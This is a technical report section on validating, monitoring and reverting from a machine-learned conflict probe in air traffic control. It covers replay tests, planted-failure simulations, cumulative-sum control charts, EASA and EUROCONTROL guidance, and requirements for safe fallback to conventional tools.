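In a replay, engineers feed the probe recorded radar tracks, flight plans and controllers' entries in the order they arrived. They should use the wind forecast that was current at the time, not a later, better one. *Operational evaluation of industrial STCA prototype for TMA specific operations*, from Europe's SESAR programme, describes the use of this method on a conventional short-term conflict alert. Researchers ran a prototype on real tracks from the airspace around Lyon and compared its alerts with those of the system already in use there.

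Replaying recorded traffic takes few resources, and shifting the tracks in time can produce thousands of conflicts. Replay can measure detection, false alerts, warning time and prediction error, but not how controllers will respond. The results also cover only the traffic that engineers choose to replay.

The other air traffic use case in EASA's paper, a learned trajectory predictor, shows how much that choice matters. EUROCONTROL engineers trained a neural network to estimate climb and descent rates for the system that computes flight paths for Europe's central flow management. The system calculates roughly 300 million trajectories a day to help balance traffic against capacity. It does not warn of conflicts.

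The data came from January 2018 to September 2020, about 370 million samples. The engineers set aside 5% of them at random for the final test, so the test covered the same period as the training. They then replayed three days of 2020 through the flow management system, and the average result improved on all three. (EASA gives no unit for these results.)

| Day replayed | Within the period of the data? | Average improvement |
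|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2020 | Yes | 5.5% |
| 10 August 2020 | Yes | 6.1% |
| 18 December 2020 | No | 4.6% |

Only one of the three days tests the network on traffic from after the training data ended, and that day showed the smallest improvement. One day is not enough to establish a decline, but a centre should keep at least the most recent few months of data out of training and use them for the replay.

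The engineers also removed flights with several climbs and descents, because they made the model worse. This would be a serious omission for a conflict probe, since controllers often create such a profile by stopping a climb below crossing traffic. EASA also reports that the engineers discarded climb rates above 1,000 feet a minute as physically unrealistic. Airliners often climb at twice that rate, and the rule removed only about 0.1% of the samples, so the figure is probably a misprint. An analyst should still check it, because a function trained without normal climbs would predict them badly.

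At the time of the report, the engineers had not yet tested how the network would handle an unknown airport or aircraft type. Engineers can run this kind of test in replay by changing an aircraft's type code, deleting an instruction or blanking out the selected height, then checking whether the probe still alerts.

### Simulation with planted failures

The simulator can show what share of the conflicts missed by the probe are also overlooked by controllers. In the earlier example, a probe that missed 8% of conflicts made the sector less safe if controllers overlooked more than 12.5% of those.

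To estimate how often controllers miss a conflict when the probe gives no alert, the centre removes some alerts and records whether the controllers find the conflicts anyway. Suppose 16 controllers each face six such conflicts and overlook ten of the 96, or 10.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 18%, which is too wide to show whether the probe makes the sector safer. The real uncertainty is larger, because each controller's six results are not independent.

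Planting more failures would narrow the interval but make the test less realistic. A controller who encounters six missing alerts in an afternoon will soon stop trusting an empty alert list. In service, the same controller might go weeks between missing alerts. It is better to plant one or two failures after a long run of correct alerts and recruit more controllers.

The centre also has to decide what counts as good performance. NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter addressed this question when they tested AI agents that control simulated traffic themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the assessment from the basic course for new NATS trainees, which follows requirements set by the UK regulator. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not been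 allowed to practise on. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report, and a certified assessor used the reports to decide the final grades.

Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient paths with an optimisation algorithm, so neither agent is a learned system.

The table shows where the assessor graded each agent satisfactory.

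| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency, so neither agent passed. Hawk improved after its developers changed it in response to the first reports. If both rounds used the same three exercises, part of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

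The safety grades are the most useful result for testing a probe. The assessor noted no losses of separation in Falcon's exercises, and Hawk also kept aircraft apart. But the assessor counted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more, whatever the wind or the pilot's reaction time. An agent that relies on a later correction fails this standard, even if the correction arrives in time. A centre that counted only losses of separation in its simulator could pass a probe that leads controllers to resolve conflicts late.

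Instructors' judgements also vary. In a separate test, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by trainees and agents, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.59. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but a correlation of that size still allows considerable disagreement, so several instructors should score each run of a probe trial.

The researchers also checked the simulator by replaying exercises that trainees had completed at the NATS college. The average horizontal error was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles. In the worst of the three exercises, about 8% of aircraft exceeded the error limit of 2.5 miles or 500 feet, and the researchers inspected those individually. A centre that plants conflicts needs the same check, because an error of 2.5 miles could remove or create a conflict.

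### Silent running and limited use

In silent running, the probe receives live data and logs its alerts, but controllers don't see them. Engineers can then find problems that tests on recorded data can miss, such as a data feed that drops the selected height or a computer that slows down in heavy traffic. EUROCONTROL's engineers made speed a requirement for their predictor, so the system has to measure how long each prediction takes and raise an alarm if it takes too long.

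Nobody sees the alerts, so they cannot influence what the controllers do. This makes the record a good baseline for later comparisons, but it contains no evidence about trust, workload or response time. Nobody will complain about nuisance alerts, so the centre should ask off-duty controllers to grade a random sample of the alerts each week.

Limited use begins when controllers see the alerts for part of the traffic. Maastricht introduced its route predictor one group of flows at a time, and a probe could be introduced the same way. The centre can now measure how quickly controllers check alerts, how often they suppress them and what they report. The results may be too favourable if managers start with quiet hours or simple flows, so before each extension the centre should check which conditions the probe has not yet been used in.

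Visible alerts also make prevented conflicts harder to count. If controllers used to resolve a conflict six minutes ahead and now do so 12 minutes ahead, engineers have to estimate how the aircraft would have flown for 12 minutes instead of six, with larger errors. The measured detection rate may change even though the probe has not. Keeping the conventional probe running in the background gives engineers a second count of conflicts.

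### How many conflicts are enough

Suppose the probe misses none of the first n conflicts. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300 this gives p = 0.99%, and the simpler approximation p ≈ 3/n gives 1%. A run of 300 conflicts without a miss therefore supports a miss rate below about 1%. At five conflicts a day, the test takes 60 days.

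If the probe misses one conflict, the test needs about 473 conflicts, or 95 days, to support the same limit. Even a probe with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing the shorter test of 300 conflicts without a miss. The calculation also assumes that conflicts are independent, but five misses on one windy afternoon may have the same cause. A 60-day test in spring would not cover winter jet streams.

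A flow that accounts for one in 20 of the sector's conflicts has one every four days. Collecting 300 would take 1,200 days, and the traffic will probably change over those three-plus years. The first 60 days yield only 15 conflicts, and even if the tool misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate for that flow is no better than 18%. The centre can pool similar flows or use time-shifted replay to create 300 conflicts for each flow. Replay is more practical, but the centre will then start limited use with live evidence for the sector as a whole and mostly artificial evidence for its quieter flows.

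Showing that the new probe is better than the old one requires data on fewer conflicts than proving a very low miss rate. EUROCONTROL used a relative standard for its approach spacing tool, requiring that the risks be no greater than in present operations. Suppose that in 300 conflicts the learned probe catches 18 that the conventional one misses, and misses six that the conventional one catches. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. This is fair evidence that the learned probe detects more conflicts overall, but it too is weak evidence of how the probe performs in a flow with 15 conflicts.

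### A control chart for missed conflicts

Once the probe is in use, the engineers want to know quickly if it gets worse. A cumulative sum chart, a standard tool in industrial quality control, adds up the evidence one conflict at a time. After each conflict on a flow, the score changes as follows:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + 19) after a miss

S(new) = max(0, S(old) − 1) after a detection

The chart trips when S reaches 40. If S starts at zero, three misses within 20 consecutive conflicts are enough to trip it. The weights suit a probe that normally misses 2% of conflicts, on a flow where the centre wants to detect a rise to 10%. A miss is five times as likely at 10% as at 2%, while a detection is only slightly less likely. The logarithms of these two ratios differ in size by a factor of about 19, which sets the weight of a miss relative to a detection.

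| True miss rate | Average number of conflicts before the chart trips | Time on a flow with one conflict every four days |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 990 | 11 years |
| 10% | 37 | 148 days |
| 30% | 10 | 40 days |

A trip at the normal rate is a false alarm. With 20 such flows, one of the charts will give a false alarm about every six and a half months, which is tolerable. Lowering the limit below 40 would speed up detection but produce more false alarms.

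In the earlier example, the miss rate rose from 2% to 30% on the failing flow and from 2% to 3.4% overall. A single chart for the whole sector would take about 270 conflicts, or 54 days, to trip. The separate chart for the flow trips only two weeks sooner, but it also shows engineers which flow to investigate.

Forty days is a long time to work with a probe that misses three conflicts in ten. Prediction error gives an earlier warning because it can also be measured on flights that are not in conflict. Suppose a flow has 40 arrivals a day, and controllers leave 20 of them alone long enough for engineers to compare the predicted height with the actual one. If the errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 600 feet, the daily average has a standard error of 134 feet, and the engineers could set the limit at three times that, about 400 feet. In the earlier example of a new agreement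 with the next centre, arrivals would be 4,000 feet below the prediction at the old starting point, so the average error would exceed the limit on the first day.

The chart of missed conflicts is still needed alongside the error chart, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and flights that controllers left alone may behave differently from those they moved. A flow with three flights a day will also take much longer to show a change than a busier one.

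### Who acts when a chart trips

At Guam, an evaluation recorded that the altitude warning was inhibited, and the warning stayed off for two more years. A chart is equally useless if nobody has to respond to it. The centre should name the people in advance:

1. The supervisor on duty tells the controllers which flow is affected and removes it from the probe's display. The supervisor does not need to wait for an explanation.
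2. An engineer reviews the missed conflicts by the end of the next working day, and checks whether the cause is the probe, its inputs or the rebuilding of the conflicts.
3. The safety manager decides whether to restore the probe on that flow, restrict it further or have it retrained. The team that trained the probe gives advice but does not make this decision.

Removing the flow at once means some withdrawals will be false alarms. That is acceptable only if controllers can work safely without the probe, which the centre has to arrange beforehand.

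### Guidance and rules in late 2026

As EASA points out, EU Regulation 2017/373 requires an air traffic service provider that changes its systems to specify monitoring criteria that will show whether the service stays safe. This applies to both learned and conventional probes, but the regulation does not set numerical values for those criteria.

The established guidance concerns short-term conflict alert, for which EUROCONTROL (2017) published guidelines in three parts. Part I includes requirements for performance and statistical analyses. EUROCONTROL describes the other parts as covering the system's life cycle and the technical details of tuning it. A centre can use the same structure for a learned probe, but the probe will need its own limits because it predicts conflicts much further ahead.

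EASA's Concept Paper addresses this more directly. Under Objective SA-02, the applicant should identify the data to record for continuous safety assessment. Under SA-03, the applicant should define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to show whether the design assumptions still hold. EASA says that specific guidance on SA-03 for air traffic management has yet to be developed.

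One assumption in EUROCONTROL's assessment of trajectory prediction needs such a check. It is that the network cannot give incorrect rates for one flight after another, because testing would reveal the fault before the network went into service. After a change of procedure, the network could well do this. The assessment also requires checks on each prediction and a fallback to conventional performance tables. These protect against an absurd climb rate, but a plausible rate that is out of date may still pass the checks.

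EASA will also initially exclude machine learning components from software assurance levels 1 and 2. In air traffic management, these levels run from 1, the most demanding, to 4. The trajectory predictor has level 4, and EUROCONTROL expects level 3 for the approach spacing tool. A centre should work out early which level its safety assessment would give a conflict probe, because level 2 would block approval for now.

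The Concept Paper is guidance, and binding rules are still in preparation. EASA proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add this general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list the second proposal at the end of May, and in a September paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) described only the first. In the same paper, EASA suggests that regulators ask how an applicant will detect and manage performance degradation and data drift after deployment.

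EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that work with little or no human involvement. The underlying law may change too. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution of 16 June, concerns amendments to the AI Act and the main European aviation safety regulation.

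Industry is writing a standard that could fill in more of the engineering detail. It covers the development and assurance of aeronautical systems that use machine learning, including ground systems. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. The draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, a supplier that promises to comply with ED-324 is committing to a text that may change.

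The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is apparently still at Version I. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the roadmap, unlike EASA's, gives no dates for AI milestones, and that the FAA intends to update it periodically. A more recent American report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluates methods for verifying learned software on board aircraft. Some of these methods may work for ground software, but the problem of conflicts that controllers have already prevented does not arise for aircraft systems.

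### Six monitoring requirements

A centre that introduces a learned probe currently has to set most of the figures itself and justify them to its regulator. The figures below are placeholders based on the calculations above.

| Requirement | Scenario | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **P-1:** By 06:00 each day, the centre has rebuilt the previous day's prevented conflicts with a conventional predictor and recorded all four measures for every flow. | M-1: the engineers lack the feedback to notice a performance shift | An auditor picks 30 days at random, finds complete records and gets the same results from a repeat of the calculation. |
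| **P-2:** The chart for each flow trips after an average of no more than 40 conflicts when the miss rate rises from 2% to 10%, and no sooner than 900 on average when it stays at 2%. | M-1 and UA-1: a failing flow disappears in the sector average | Delete alerts at random from recorded logs to produce each miss rate, and run the chart 1,000 times. |
| **P-3:** On flows with at least 20 usable flights a day, the error chart trips within two days of a change of procedure that shifts heights by 1,000 feet or positions by 5 miles. | M-3 and UA-6: the engineers retrain only after months of late alerts | Replay a month of traffic with one flow's descent point moved, and repeat for a moved route. |
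| **P-4:** A controller and an engineer review every loss of separation, and every justified short-term alert that had no earlier probe alert, within one working day. | UA-1: both the probe and the rebuilding overlook the same conflict | Compare the short-term alert log with the review file for three months. No case may be absent. |
| **P-5:** Within 15 minutes of a trip, the supervisor removes the affected flow from the display and tells the controllers. Only the safety manager can restore it. | M-1: the chart shows the shift but nobody acts | Send an unannounced test trip twice a year, on different shifts, and time the response. |
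| **P-6:** A new version replaces the old one only after replay of at least 300 conflicts per flow and 60 days of silent running, with no flow on which it misses significantly more conflicts. P-1 to P-5 then apply to it for at least a full year. | M-2 and M-4: a better average hides a worse flow, or checking stops before the summer storms | Give the release team a version that engineers have deliberately made worse on one flow. The team must reject it. |

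## Going back to conventional tools

Reversion means withdrawing the learned tool during operations and working with the conventional tool or none. Removing a suspect flow from the probe's display is a limited form of reversion. Reversion stops controllers from relying on a faulty probe, but it also changes their tools while aircraft are in the sector. An analyst should therefore treat it as a control action that can itself be unsafe in several ways.

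### Five unsafe reversions

The supervisor on duty gives the order, and alarms and controllers' reports provide the feedback. All five entries in the table lead to H-1, a violation of the separation minimum.

| STPA heading | Unsafe reversion | Loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | **UR-1:** The supervisor leaves the learned probe in use after it has lost an input it needs | The alarm appears only on an engineer's screen, and the engineer takes it for a display fault. A controller sees an empty conflict list and clears an aircraft to climb into the traffic above. |
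| Provided when wrong | **UR-2:** The supervisor withdraws the whole probe in a traffic peak because of a minor fault | The planning controller spends several minutes comparing the old conflict list with the new one. Neither controller notices two other aircraft converging at the same height. |
| Provided when wrong | **UR-3:** The supervisor withdraws the probe at one position but not at the next | The northern sector still uses the learned probe and offers an aircraft at a new height because no alert appears. The southern controller accepts it, assuming that a working probe has checked the height. |
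| Too late | **UR-4:** The supervisor reverts long after the alarm | The supervisor waits 40 minutes for a diagnosis. By then the controllers have cleared a dozen climbs with the faulty probe, and one leads to a conflict that they discover too late. |
| Stopped too soon | **UR-5:** The supervisor restores the learned probe before anyone understands the fault | The alarm clears because a faulty data feed has briefly recovered. The feed fails again an hour later, when the controllers have gone back to trusting an empty list. |

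A supervisor who waits for a peak to pass avoids UR-2 but risks UR-4. Let *m* be the share of conflicts that the faulty probe misses, *k* the share of those that controllers also overlook, and *u* the share of all conflicts they would overlook just after losing the probe. If controllers deal with every conflict the probe shows, reverting at once is safer when

m · k > u

Suppose *k* is 20% and *u* is 3% during a traffic peak. If the probe misses 30% of conflicts, controllers who keep using it will overlook 6%, which is more than *u*, so the supervisor should revert immediately. If it misses 5%, they will overlook only 1%, which is less than *u*, so it is safer to wait. Nobody can estimate these figures while an alarm is sounding, so the centre has to decide beforehand, from simulator trials, which alarms require immediate reversion at which traffic levels.

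Removing a single flow is easier. The flow in the earlier example has one conflict every four days, so controllers lose little help when its alerts disappear. The 15-minute limit in P-5 can therefore apply even during a peak.

### Choices in the change-over

An automatic trigger works within seconds and does not depend on anyone noticing an alarm, but a false alarm could remove the probe during a traffic peak. For *Designing Graceful Degradation into Complex Systems*, Edwards and Lee interviewed 12 retired controllers from California about failures and bad weather. The effect of a problem depended partly on whether controllers expected it and so could plan for it, whether it built up gradually, and how long it lasted.

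A supervisor can give controllers notice and choose when to revert, but may be busy or reluctant to slow the traffic. Individual controllers may be the first to see bad alerts, but UR-3 becomes likely if each can switch the probe off separately. The system could reasonably warn everyone automatically and leave the supervisor to order the reversion. If the supervisor does not respond within a few minutes, the system should revert by itself.

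The conventional probe can run all the time or start only when needed. Running it all the time keeps it ready for immediate use and gives engineers the second count of conflicts that monitoring needs, but the centre must then maintain two probes. Starting it only when needed saves some of that work, but it must first load every flight plan and every instruction entered since. A fault in the probe could also stay hidden until the centre reverts to conventional tools. Old equipment adds to this risk. The National Transportation Safety Board once investigated computer outages at the five American en-route centres with the oldest display computers. Running the probe all the time is probably worth the extra maintenance if the safety case relies on the conventional probe.

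The two probes will not list exactly the same conflicts. Suppose the learned probe lists three pairs of aircraft and the conventional one lists four, with two pairs in common. Switching directly to the conventional probe would remove one pair before anyone had judged it. This is UA-9, an alert that disappears while the conflict may still exist. It is safer to show all five pairs and keep each one on display until a controller has dealt with it. At 30 seconds a pair, dealing with all five takes two and a half minutes.

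Controllers' entries also have to be kept when the system goes back to conventional tools. EUROCONTROL (2009) published a hazard assessment of STCA at Semmerzake, the Belgian military control centre. One hazard was that handing over an aircraft erased the block of heights a controller had entered for it. This led to nuisance alerts until the next controller entered the block again.

Controllers need to know which traffic the fault affects, which tool they now have and when the fault began. They may have cleared climbs since then because no alert appeared, and should check those clearances again. EUROCONTROL's (2009) outline safety case for STCA requires written procedures for losing the alert and for telling controllers about changes that might degrade it. The participants at Semmerzake proposed marking an aircraft's label whenever the system suppresses its alerts. A mark is harder to forget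 than a single announcement, particularly after a change of shift.

The centre can also reduce traffic before reverting. This avoids UR-2, but controllers have to work with the faulty probe until traffic falls. If the fault is serious, the supervisor should order the centre to revert and reduce traffic at the same time, but for a minor fault it is better to reduce traffic first or wait for a quiet hour.

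### Independence of the fallback and STCA

Going back to the conventional probe helps only if the fault has not affected it too. Shorrock and Straeter (2004), in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, point out that a backup will also fail eventually, and that a common cause can affect several redundant systems.

If two probes each miss 5% of conflicts for unrelated reasons, both will miss 0.25% of conflicts. But if two of those five percentage points come from a shared cause, both will miss about 2.1%, more than eight times as many.

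A shared trajectory predictor is the most dangerous common cause. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute towards crossing traffic at 35,000 feet. Most flights on this route level off at 34,000 feet, so the learned predictor forecasts that this one will too, although a controller has mistakenly cleared it to 36,000. The learned probe gives no alert. If STCA uses the same prediction, it gives none either until the aircraft passes 34,000 feet, when the vertical separation is already less than 1,000 feet. An STCA that extends the present climb in a straight line could give a warning up to two minutes earlier.

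The straight-line method would also give a nuisance alert for every flight that does level off at 34,000 feet. Engineers should not try to reduce these alerts by giving STCA the learned trajectories, because the two warnings would then fail together.

STCA does not need these trajectories. In EUROCONTROL's outline, STCA's essential inputs are surveillance tracks and a set of parameters for each region of airspace. Optional flight data, such as the height a controller has cleared, make alerts more relevant, but STCA then depends on those data too. The Semmerzake participants found that a wrongly entered height could suppress an STCA alert until there was little or no time left, and did not identify a remedy. If the probe relies on the same entry, one typing error can cause both to fail.

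| Input or component | Can the tools share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted trajectories | No | One wrong path would hide a conflict from every tool |
| Learned estimates of mass, speed or route | No | The conventional probe would inherit the learned tool's errors |
| Alert thresholds and suppression zones | No | One bad edit could silence every tool |
| Computers and conflict-checking software | No | One crash or programming error could stop every tool |
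| Controllers' entries | The two probes can, but STCA must still work when an entry is wrong or missing | Both probes need to know about planned climbs and turns |
| Wind forecast | The two probes can | STCA looks only about two minutes ahead and does not need it |
| Radar tracks | Yes, but taken before any learned processing | Separate radar networks are rarely practical |

Because all the tools depend on radar, reversion cannot protect against a radar failure. The centre then has to restrict traffic.

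### From the alarm to a stable sector

The timeline below uses illustrative numbers. Suppose the surveillance system stops supplying the altitudes that pilots have selected, and an automatic check detects this. The learned probe depends on those altitudes, but the conventional probe still works because it uses the altitudes that controllers enter.

The average number of aircraft in a sector is the entry rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. If 60 aircraft enter an hour and each stays for 15 minutes, the sector holds 15 on average. The centre has found in its simulator that controllers can safely handle ten with the conventional probe, so the entry rate must fall to 40 an hour.

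| Minutes after the alarm | Event | Aircraft in the sector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The supervisor and both controllers see a warning that the learned probe is unreliable | 15 |
| 1 | The supervisor orders reversion, asks the neighbouring sectors to reduce the flow and calls in a third controller | 15 |
| 2 | Every position changes to the conventional probe, which was already running | 15 |
| 2 to 5 | The planning controller checks the five open pairs while the third controller rechecks recent climbs | 15 |
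| 12 | The lower entry rate takes effect | 15 |
| 27 | The last aircraft admitted at the old rate leaves | 10 |
| 30 | The supervisor confirms that the sector is stable | 10 |

For 12 minutes the sector holds 50% more aircraft than the fallback limit, and the count takes another 15 minutes to fall to that limit. If the conventional probe needed six minutes to start, the controllers would have no reliable probe until minute 8.

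If the alarm came during a peak with 18 aircraft, the sector would start eight aircraft over its limit instead of five. It would still drop to its limit at minute 27, because the timing depends on how long flights take to cross the sector. The supervisor could reduce the load sooner by splitting the sector between two pairs of controllers, if enough staff were available.

Going back to conventional tools would be harder during a thunderstorm. Edwards and Lee asked their controllers to imagine a sector with 20 aircraft, first without problems, then with a failed data link, then with a storm, and finally with both. They concluded that such problems can compound one another. The fallback limit should therefore be lower in bad weather.

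### Evidence on losing the aid

EUROCONTROL's outline safety case covers STCA, not conflict probes, but it helps to show whether a known loss is worse than an unreliable tool.

| Hazard | Controllers' ability to resolve conflicts | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| STCA gives no warnings | Slightly impaired | Tell controllers as soon as possible and provide a temporary alternative |
| STCA does not reliably draw attention to conflicts | Partially impaired | Training and a clear policy |
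| The controller does not react effectively | Partially impaired | Training and a clear policy |
| There are too many nuisance or false alerts | Partially impaired | The controller switches STCA off |

The safety staff who made this assessment therefore expected a total loss to do less harm than an unreliable alert, which supports going back to conventional tools early. But they did a desk study of a generic design and left formal severities and probabilities for each air traffic service to set.

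They also reasoned that losing STCA only removes its benefit. If it helped controllers detect 100 more conflicts per sector each year, losing the alerts up to ten times a year might not matter much. This reasoning applies to a learned probe only if the centre has not raised its traffic limits because of the probe. In the timeline, the sector can safely hold ten aircraft with the conventional probe but normally holds 15. Losing the learned probe leaves controllers with 15 aircraft and a tool suited to ten, which may be worse than before the centre introduced the learned probe.

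At Semmerzake, controllers, engineers and safety experts identified 27 hazards in a two-day workshop. In 16 of them STCA gave less benefit than it should, and in the other 11 it could make the situation worse. The participants put 13 hazards in the more severe of two classes. They covered only four of the seven planned traffic scenarios and did not estimate how often any hazard would occur. They also found it hard to judge failures of STCA because controllers kept it switched off most of the time, as military manoeuvres set off so many unwanted alerts.

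A simulator study offers some reassurance about suddenly losing advanced tools. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) had 20 professional controllers work a busy sector, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. For the first eight minutes, the controllers had advanced tools, including one that made small speed changes to resolve conflicts. The researchers then removed these tools for eight minutes and brought them back with faults for the last eight, when some conflicts that the system marked as handled were not resolved. Neither expert ratings nor a combined performance score differed significantly between the three phases.

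This result does not show that reverting to conventional tools is harmless. The combined score used experts' ratings, self-ratings and the time controllers took to answer a pop-up question, but did not count overlooked conflicts. Every controller went through the phases in the same order, so practice could have hidden a decline. And when the advanced tools disappeared, the controllers returned to equipment similar to today's. The study therefore tested the effect of losing a tool unexpectedly, but not the loss of skill after years of relying on it.

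Fatigue may also matter. In the student experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, for each point that participants' fatigue rose above their own average, they were 1.40 times less likely to resolve a conflict the automation had missed. This is a reason to bring in a rested third controller, as in the timeline.

### Failures at control centres

Past failures show how centres limit traffic when they lose a system, but the cases documented here involved communications, radar and flight data, not conflict probes.

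A telecommunications failure on 13 November 2026 halted US departures for more than four hours and disrupted radio contact and radar data. *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles* (Bohrer and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that a contractor had been replacing old copper wire with fibre that afternoon. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the system had received more than 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Aircraft already in the air landed safely under established procedures. Two days later, officials expected airlines to need the rest of the day to recover their schedules, according to Scripps News' *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog* (2026).

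Stopping departures limits how many aircraft controllers must handle with reduced information, but a centre still needs procedures for the aircraft already flying.

The failure at Britain's Swanwick control centre on 12 December 2014 is closer to the loss of a probe, because it involved flight data. ITPro's *London air traffic failure* reports that the centre restricted traffic for several hours and that the cause was reportedly a single line of code. A conventional probe also depends on flight data, so a similar fault could disable both the learned probe and its fallback.

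These cases also show why a supervisor may hesitate. Restricting traffic causes immediate and visible disruption, while keeping a faulty probe may have no visible effect for weeks. The centre should therefore tell supervisors in advance that it will not blame them for reverting as a precaution, even if this proves unnecessary.

### Whether an unused fallback becomes unsafe

Critics can object that a seldom-used fallback becomes less safe every year. If a sector reverts to conventional tools four times a year, with two of its 30 qualified controllers on duty each time, each controller will experience a reversion on average once every 3.75 years. Between reversions, engineers may neglect the conventional probe's route data and aircraft tables.

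The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described how automation can erode the human abilities it was meant to improve. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* illustrates this with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The automatic flight system handed control to the crew after faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled. Investigators listed a lack of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes. Guidelines now recommend that pilots practise manual flying regularly.

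Aviation guidance on *Skill Fade* similarly warns that a skill is more likely to decay the longer it goes unused, but there is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens to controllers. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) describes a simulator test of ways to measure skill decay, with only five military controllers. It also notes that retention training is expensive and sometimes unnecessary. The study is too small and preliminary to give a centre a safe practice interval, so the centre has to measure skill decay in its own controllers.

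To meet the objection, a centre needs both to keep the conventional probe running permanently and to give controllers regular practice. Running the probe permanently lets engineers find missing routes and software faults early, but controllers get no practice if they only ever see the learned probe's alerts. Regular practice maintains their skills but does not check the software between sessions.

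Controllers who practise with conventional tools on live traffic lose the learned probe's benefits while they do so. Practising in quiet hours makes this less risky but does not prepare them for a reversion at peak traffic, which they should practise in the simulator. If they cannot handle traffic at the fallback limit there, the centre should lower the limit or increase the practice.

### Eight reversion requirements

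The figures are placeholders, which a centre would replace with results from its own simulator.

| Requirement | Scenario | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **R-1:** Within ten seconds of a failed input check, a warning appears at every position that uses the learned probe. | UR-1: the alarm reaches only an engineer | Cut each input in turn on a test system and time the warning at every position. |
| **R-2:** If the supervisor neither orders nor rejects reversion within three minutes of a serious alarm, the system reverts by itself. | UR-1 and UR-4: the supervisor is absent or waits for a diagnosis | Run ten unannounced simulator exercises, including some with no supervisor present. |
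| **R-3:** All positions change within ten seconds of one another. The system names any that does not, to the supervisor and the neighbouring sectors. | UR-3: two sectors work with different probes | Block the command to one position at a time. |
| **R-4:** No open conflict disappears during the change until a controller dismisses it or the aircraft have passed. | UA-9: the two probes list different pairs | Replay 100 reversions in which the lists differ. No pair may be lost. |
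| **R-5:** Errors in the learned predictor have no effect on the conventional probe or STCA. | UR-1 and UA-1: one error defeats every tool | Replay a day's traffic twice, the second time with the learned predictions deleted or shifted by 30 seconds. The other tools' alert logs must be identical. |
| **R-6:** The sector reaches its fallback limit within 30 minutes. Until then, controllers overlook no more conflicts than the safety case allows. | UR-2: reversion in a peak overloads the controllers | Revert at peak traffic in the simulator, with conflicts planted in the first 12 minutes. Repeat with a thunderstorm. |
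| **R-7:** The system restores the learned probe only after the safety manager has recorded the cause and a successful replay of the traffic from the period of the fault. | UR-5: the alarm clears but the fault remains | Try to restore the probe with each record missing. The system must refuse. |
| **R-8:** Each controller works with the conventional probe for at least four hours a month and completes a simulated peak-hour reversion every six months. | UR-2: controllers have lost practice with the fallback | Check the rosters, and compare each controller's detection of planted conflicts with the previous session. |
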